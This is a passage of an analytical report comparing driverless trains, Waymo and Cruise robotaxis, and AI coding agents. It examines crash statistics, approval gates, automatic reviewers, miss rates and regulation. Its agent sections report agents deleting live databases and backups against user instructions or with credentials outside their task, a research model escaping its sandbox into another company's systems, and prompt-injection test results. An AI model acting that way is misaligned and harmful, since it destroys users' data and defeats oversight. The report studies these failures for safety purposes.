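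In an unusual situation, a driverless car can request information from a remote worker, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The cars' record therefore includes the effect of remote help, much as the record of an unattended metro includes the work of its controllers.

### The record and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes the comparison itself, using methods that its researchers described in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Through June 2026, it found:

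| Crashes per million miles in which | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone was reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| an airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| anyone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The last row corresponds to 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts crashes of these kinds in which something touched one of its driverless cars, regardless of who was at fault and even if the car had stopped in the road. It excludes only crashes in which its car was parked in a valid space.

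It builds the human benchmark in three steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties it serves, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
2. For injury crashes, it allows for those that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these are 32% of the total, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68.
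3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

The second step raises the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without it, their rate would be 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, a difference due mostly to the human benchmarks. An error in a city's benchmark could easily shift its percentage by more than any recent change in the cars.

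The comparison does not correct for some differences between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo has no figures for miles driven by time of day. Its cars also spend part of their time empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

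### What other researchers found

The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless and test cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This dealt with the reporting problem without adding unreported crashes to the human total. Only 22% of the incidents that qualified as crashes on public roads met this standard, even counting the "maybes".

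Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used very different human injury rates, 1.49 and 3.77 per million miles. The studies are not fully independent, though, because both rely on mileage that only Waymo knows and that no law requires it to publish.

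Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 40% less often, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and the difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's larger count, these front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles than for the general population of drivers. The reduction was still 90% compared with people driving recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of it.

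Teoh and colleagues warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a car "safe", since the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" before they expand (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Both objections concern how much safer the cars must be. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same kind of street.

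### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. Even if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement.

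Waymo's total is close to the required 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and somebody died. The death counts even though few people would blame the Waymo car, because the figures for human drivers also include blameless ones. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

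The national death rate is the wrong comparison for city streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The actual number is probably between one and three, since Waymo counts only three crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone (it leaves out cases where it could not obtain the police report). A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or fewer fatal crashes less than 2% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but does not yet prove it, and Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths.

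Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a more general argument about the limits of testing. Suppose that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that engineers had no idea of its failure rate beforehand, so they gave every possible rate equal weight. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

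t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another. Engineers who want to be 99% sure of the next year need 99 years of running without failure first. Demonstrating a target of one failure in a billion hours this way would take far too long. Engineers can do better if they have good reasons to expect a low failure rate before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual reasons, including careful development, backup versions of the software and formal proof, and concluded that none was strong enough to make up for the missing test hours. They argued that nobody can demonstrate that such systems are safe enough, not that the systems are unsafe.

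Their argument matters less for cars than for railway signalling, because human drivers set a much easier target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, while the strictest grade of signalling allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A large fleet can reach the target for cars. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four areas by December 2025 and added about 92 million there in the next six months. At that rate, it can cover 275 million miles in a year and a half.

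### What a software update does to the record

All of these calculations treat the 271 million miles as the record of one system, but Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Reimer points out that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. On the strictest view, miles driven before a release don't count toward that release's record.

Waymo pools all releases because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and it says recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Past results give some support for pooling. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and the figure was 82% after 271 million. A reduction that has lasted through many releases is good evidence that Waymo's way of checking them works on average, but it does not guarantee that the next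 release will be as safe.

A bad software release would be noticed sooner if it caused more of the common kinds of crash than if it caused more of the rare ones. At about 15 million miles a month, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 10, so a release that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would show up within weeks. Over the same distance, human drivers would have only about three serious-injury crashes a month and one fatal crash about every three months. A release that doubled the risk of a fatal crash could run for years, or be replaced by the next update, before the number of deaths revealed the problem.

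An update can also fail to fix the fault it was written for. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the software had prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November, but its cars passed more school buses in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB is investigating those incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents came after it (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)).

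Passing a stopped school bus seldom causes a crash, so these incidents barely affect the 82% figure. Whoever approves the cars needs to count these incidents separately.

### Cruise and the missing part of the account

Until October 2023, Waymo had a serious competitor in San Francisco, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. That August, the Public Utilities Commission had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

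Waymo's and Cruise's crash records were already very different. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo's driverless cars in the city had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after deployment. Overall, Cruise had 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, about four times Waymo's rate. The comparison with Uber is uncertain because Waymo and Cruise had to report even trivial contacts, but the comparison between the two companies is fairer. Different streets and hours may explain some of the gap, but a regulator relying on measured performance had reason to ask about it.

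On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software then classified the crash as a side impact and began the usual response, pulling over. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 m. Pulling over normally puts a car in a safe state, but here it made her injuries worse. Engineers from Exponent, a firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to study the crash, thought that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

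Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reported in January 2024 that employees had intended the video to show what happened without their explaining it, that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a criminal case, admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

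On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, leaving it permission only to test with a driver. Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

A single crash is weak evidence about a crash rate. Cruise's omission was more damaging than the crash, because regulators had approved the company on evidence it supplied. If a company omits the worst part of one crash, regulators cannot be confident in its other reports or in a record of miles based on them.

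### Waymo loses the freeways and keeps the streets

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. Its published comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% figure provides no evidence about freeway rides.

In May 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, issued a recall and brought the rides back gradually from late July. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three probably involved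 the cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although Sataua dates that event to 5 November. Another Waymo car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order applied to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo again stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

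None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem. Some human drivers also enter closed lanes, and the DMV did not know how often. It still had good reason not to wait for a crash, because a car at freeway speed can easily kill a road worker and the May corrections had not worked.

City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week. The DMV could treat city and freeway service separately because the fault arose on freeways and the permits can specify types of road. Waymo also had a collision at a city intersection, after one of its cars followed the directions of a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November and kept driving at city intersections, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over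 Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo has put human operators back in its cars on freeways, where it still tests with specialists behind the wheel. The incidents were frequent enough for these tests to show whether the cars have improved. If the three on 9 November count as one event, there were nine events in 40 days. If nothing had improved, the chance of two weeks of similar driving without another event would be about 5%, provided that Waymo counts every time a specialist has to keep the car out of a closed lane.

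The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections are effective. Waymo was still working on them on 30 November. Its interim remedy was to stop all 4,488 recalled cars from using freeways without a driver. By early December, there was no public sign that the DMV had lifted the ban.

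## AI agents: what approval gates do now, and what is known when they are lifted

No authority decides whether an AI agent may run without human approval, as California does for Waymo's driverless taxis, and users can usually switch the approval gate off themselves. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the gate with an automatic reviewer by default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed measurements of what people and automatic reviewers catch, but both companies sell agents, and most of the measurements concern coding.

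### Which actions wait for a person

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, and can edit files and run commands in a chosen folder, but it has to ask before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). For an office agent, the step that needs approval might be sending an email or changing a customer's record.

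Few of agents' actions are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public service. Of these, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. A gate that covered only irreversible actions would therefore stop an agent about 8 times per 1,000 actions, if software could identify them beforehand. That is difficult because a command to delete something looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

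### How users switch the gate off

People manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. In the same study, newer users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. They had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Stepping in prevents damage only if the user is watching and can react before the damage is done.

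By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. About half of command-line users had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI.

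### What takes the gate's place

Developers combine several substitutes:

- A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits the files and networks an agent can reach.
- A list of allowed actions or destinations lets routine work through. OpenAI lets its own staff's agents reach expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
- An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that approves or blocks each proposed action.
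- A spending limit caps the money or computing time an agent can use before it has to stop.
- Undo restores an earlier state. Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits inside a project without review because programmers keep old versions of their files and can compare them.

The sandbox is the closest of these to automatic train protection, since it enforces a limit without judging whether an action is wise. It stays in place when a person no longer approves the agent's actions. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Auto-review*, specifies that the agent keeps the same limits on files and networks and only the reviewer changes.

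Anthropic's automatic reviewer judges the agent's proposed actions. It reads those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

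Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much work this saves with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer instead of the user. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found an acceptable alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

### What people catch

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August that they approved 97%. These rates don't show whether users were paying attention. If 2 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all requests, and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100%.

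An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, without any risk that it would run. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer. Its published totals imply these results:

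| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic reviewer caught 89%. Adding a tester as a second check after the reviewer would have helped little, raising the share caught to 89.6%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's.

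Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer who gets hundreds of prompts a day soon passes 50, and Washington's Metro controllers also got too many alarms before the Fort Totten crash. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

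The experiment probably underestimates what a careful owner would catch, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose customers depend on a database has a reason to read a command that deletes it. In an independent commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people out, but notes that the automatic reviewer still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation.

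People seem to review better when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste or priorities rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of cases). A person at an approval gate can notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, an unwritten duty like the train driver's noticing rough track. A reviewer that blocks only dangerous actions does not take over this duty, and the experiment did not measure it.

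Anthropic tested whether the automatic reviewer was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The experiment compares the reviewer with inattentive people, whereas Waymo's standard is an attentive driver. On the company's evidence, the reviewer was at least as safe. But Anthropic had written in March that the change to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

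### How much automatic reviewers miss

The published miss rates vary widely with the test:

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
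| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of hostile instructions in what the agent reads | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic cases, but it reflects only about 9 misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

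An outside test produced a far worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Claude Code's reviewer missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 scenarios deliberately designed to leave unclear what the user had permitted. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions in ordinary work. But real instructions are often vague, and the companies' tests may contain too few vague ones.

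Nobody has published a miss rate for ordinary work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring system misses in such work. Experts could check directly by rereading a random sample of approved actions. But if one approved action in 10,000 is dangerous, the 3/n rule implies that they would have to read 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This is weaker evidence for the automatic reviewer than it looks. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in automatic mode, the share with serious harm would fall without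 any gain in safety. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Another test covered prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automatic reviewer on. If all the attempts are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate, but ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to have similar results. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even without the reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer helps.

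For an OpenAI model, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Auto-review probably helped there, but full access also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of the difference.

Lifting the gate also lets agents run for longer, which may lead them to attempt more dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In the experiment, testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the automatic reviewer did. On those figures, the change would do net harm only if agents attempted more than about eight times as many dangerous actions. Longer runs don't necessarily produce that large an increase, so net harm seems unlikely for an inattentive user. For a user who catches 80% of dangerous commands, less than a doubling of attempts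 would be enough to cause net harm.

### Three incidents and their gates

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. His instruction was only text that the agent was supposed to follow, and no software blocked the command until he approved it. A real approval gate might well have helped, because Lemkin was watching closely and had already decided that nothing should change. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which also protects users who are not watching.

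PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder (Crane, 2026), says that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in a test area when its credentials failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a credential found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data. The hosting company asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

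A gate at the hosting company would have given someone a chance to see that the volume held live data. But the experiment with testers suggests that many people would have clicked "yes", particularly if they believed the agent was working in a test area. A credential that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was paying attention, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it reversible.

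In December 2025, an incident involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, disrupted a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer involved had a role with broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But setting an agent's permissions is part of deciding how much it may do alone, so the incident can be both. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Of the incidents here, this is the most similar to the return of crews to the trains in Yokohama, although Amazon has announced no condition for removing the second person again.

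Other cases have followed, including one in which an agent deleted 48,000 files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count can't show whether agents cause damage more often than people without the number of actions the agents took over the same period and comparable figures for people doing the same jobs.

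### OpenAI's reviews, safety cases and halt system

OpenAI tightened its controls after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to a detailed summary by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

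OpenAI comes closest to removing an operator when it moves a model from research to staff use. During research, the model runs in a sandbox. Staff then use it with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, automatic review and monitoring. Before the move, it tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-review. The summary does not mention a minimum share of dangerous actions that Auto-review must catch before staff may stop approving actions themselves.

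OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for safety cases, but for training rather than for lifting approval gates. It argues that companies should have to produce these structured safety documents before they continue any training of their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

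OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, already in use, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. It covers OpenAI's research computers, not the agents that customers run.

Most of the delay in stopping an agent can come before anyone decides to stop it. On 20 September 2026, a research agent gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Carrying out the decision in 35 seconds would have saved little of that time. The ability to halt an agent also cannot replace an approval gate for fast, irreversible actions, since the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds to act.

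### What binds the companies

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have made voluntary commitments to the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

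Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. No provision described in these articles would set a test for letting an agent act without approval, though the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give developers a reason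 to set their own.

California and the European Union have binding rules for the largest AI models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet them. These rules cover catastrophic and "systemic" risks, which are far more severe than the loss of one company's database. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The grades measure companies' commitments and don't show whether a particular agent is safe without an operator.

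The closest thing to a law about operators is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, the weakness that Anthropic's testers showed. The article is binding law but does not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that only edits a company's software would generally fall outside these rules.

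Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no test for removing an approval step. It requires approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait. At least two qualified people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

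## What the cases share and where they differ

Paris relied on mathematical proof, Rio Tinto on millions of kilometres with a driver aboard, and Waymo on a long record of driving. The table compares these cases with the others.

| Case | What the operator did | Main evidence | Who judged it | Safe state | What later went wrong | Did the operator return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, lines 14 and 1 | Line 14 was new and had none; on line 1, drove and watched the doors and platform edge | Proof of the software; for line 1, also a task analysis | RATP and state authorities | Stopped train | No bug reported in line 14's proved code in early service | No |
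| Nuremberg, U3 and U2 | Drove and watched the platform | Night tests, trial operation without passengers | Technical supervisory authority | Stopped train | Minor door and routing faults | No, but staff rode along at first |
| Osaka | Rode along | Probably ten years with staff aboard | Unclear | Stopped train | Hit the buffer in 1993; 215 injured | Yes, for about six years |
| Yokohama | Drove, then rode along | Probably two years of automatic running with crew; design reviews for later trains | Prefectural governor, for later trains | Stopped train | Ran backwards in 2019; 17 injured | Yes, for three months |
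| Washington | Supervises automatic driving | Counts of overruns and red signals passed | Safety commission | Stopped train | Collision in 2009, nine dead; overruns since 2024 | Never left; drove by hand for most of 2009–2024 |
| Rio Tinto | Drove, watched the line, dealt with faults | 3 million km with drivers aboard | National regulator, independent assessors | Stopped train | Three derailments and a collision, 2022–2024 | No |
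| US flight engineer | Managed engines, fuel and cabin pressure; kept a lookout | Workload tests, 14 years of service | FAA, then a presidential task force | Level flight, for a while | Nobody measured the effect separately | No |
| Second pilot in cruise (proposed) | Checks the other pilot, takes over if needed | Task comparison, simulator experiments | EASA | Level flight, for a while | Not approved | Never left |
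| Cruise | Drove, then supervised | Testing and the company's own reports | Two California agencies | Stopped car | Dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | Could test only with a driver; later closed |
| Waymo | Drove, then supervised | Miles with operators aboard, simulated crashes; later 271 million driverless miles | Waymo and two California agencies | Stopped car | Passed school buses, entered closed freeway lanes | On freeways only |

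### Separate protection

Every railway in the table that ran unattended trains used ATP. This is the most consistent pattern among the trains, but having ATP is not enough evidence of safety on its own. In Yokohama, the ATP read the train's direction from the same two wires as the motors, so the fault that sent the train backwards also kept the ATP from detecting the reversal. A railway also has to show that its ATP still works when the driving system has failed.

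Aviation does not fit the pattern. McLucas and colleagues found in their 1981 report that the third crew member was often the first to see a conflicting aircraft. They also asked the FAA to give its highest priority to keeping aircraft apart, and welcomed its plans for collision avoidance equipment. Airlines therefore lost a lookout before they had the equipment that could help replace one. Air traffic controllers were still a separate safeguard. A driverless car has less outside help, because nothing like railway signalling guarantees that the road ahead is clear.

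### Changing the surroundings

Most of the railways also changed the line to suit automated trains. RATP installed platform doors, and Rio Tinto put sensors at its main level crossings. British requirements extend to depots, where the Office of Rail and Road wants a physical barrier between unattended trains and trains with drivers. It also wants controllers to be alerted whenever someone uses an official access point to the track.

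Nuremberg is an exception, because it left its platforms open and relied on sensors to stop the train. Waymo cannot rebuild a city, so it chooses where to drive and maps the streets first. This preparation stops working when the street changes, such as when a construction crew closes a freeway lane.

### More than one kind of evidence

Most companies combined several kinds of evidence because each kind leaves something out. RATP's proofs did not cover passengers, and Rio Tinto's trial with drivers could not test how well response teams would replace them.

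The best counterexample is Yokohama's return to unattended running, which depended almost entirely on design changes. Those changes were enough because the question was narrow and engineers could answer it by cutting a wire. They have no equally simple test of whether a whole line is as safe without drivers as with them.

The conclusion drawn from an operating record can depend on which accidents are counted. The FAA compared accident rates for two-person and three-person crews, leaving out accidents that a crew could not have influenced, and found a significantly lower rate for two-person crews. McLucas and colleagues applied the FAA's criteria more consistently and removed another 50 accidents. The rate for two-person crews was then slightly higher than for three-person crews, but the difference was not significant.

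### People in the control centre

Railways that removed the driver usually left the difficult decisions to people in a control centre. The flight engineer's work instead stayed in the cockpit, where the two remaining pilots and simpler equipment took it over.

Controllers can decide what to do with a stopped train, but they are a poor substitute for a driver in the seconds before an accident. According to Myanmar Digital News, three people were monitoring the Yokohama line and learned that something was wrong only when the crash triggered an emergency stop. The train hit the buffer about eight seconds after it started, so the controllers had almost no chance to intervene.

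Automation can also give controllers more to do. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from ATO did not fit their existing software and procedures. Better software might solve that problem, but a task analysis that lists only the driver's old duties would miss it, because the extra work falls on the controllers.

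### One line, one fleet, one version

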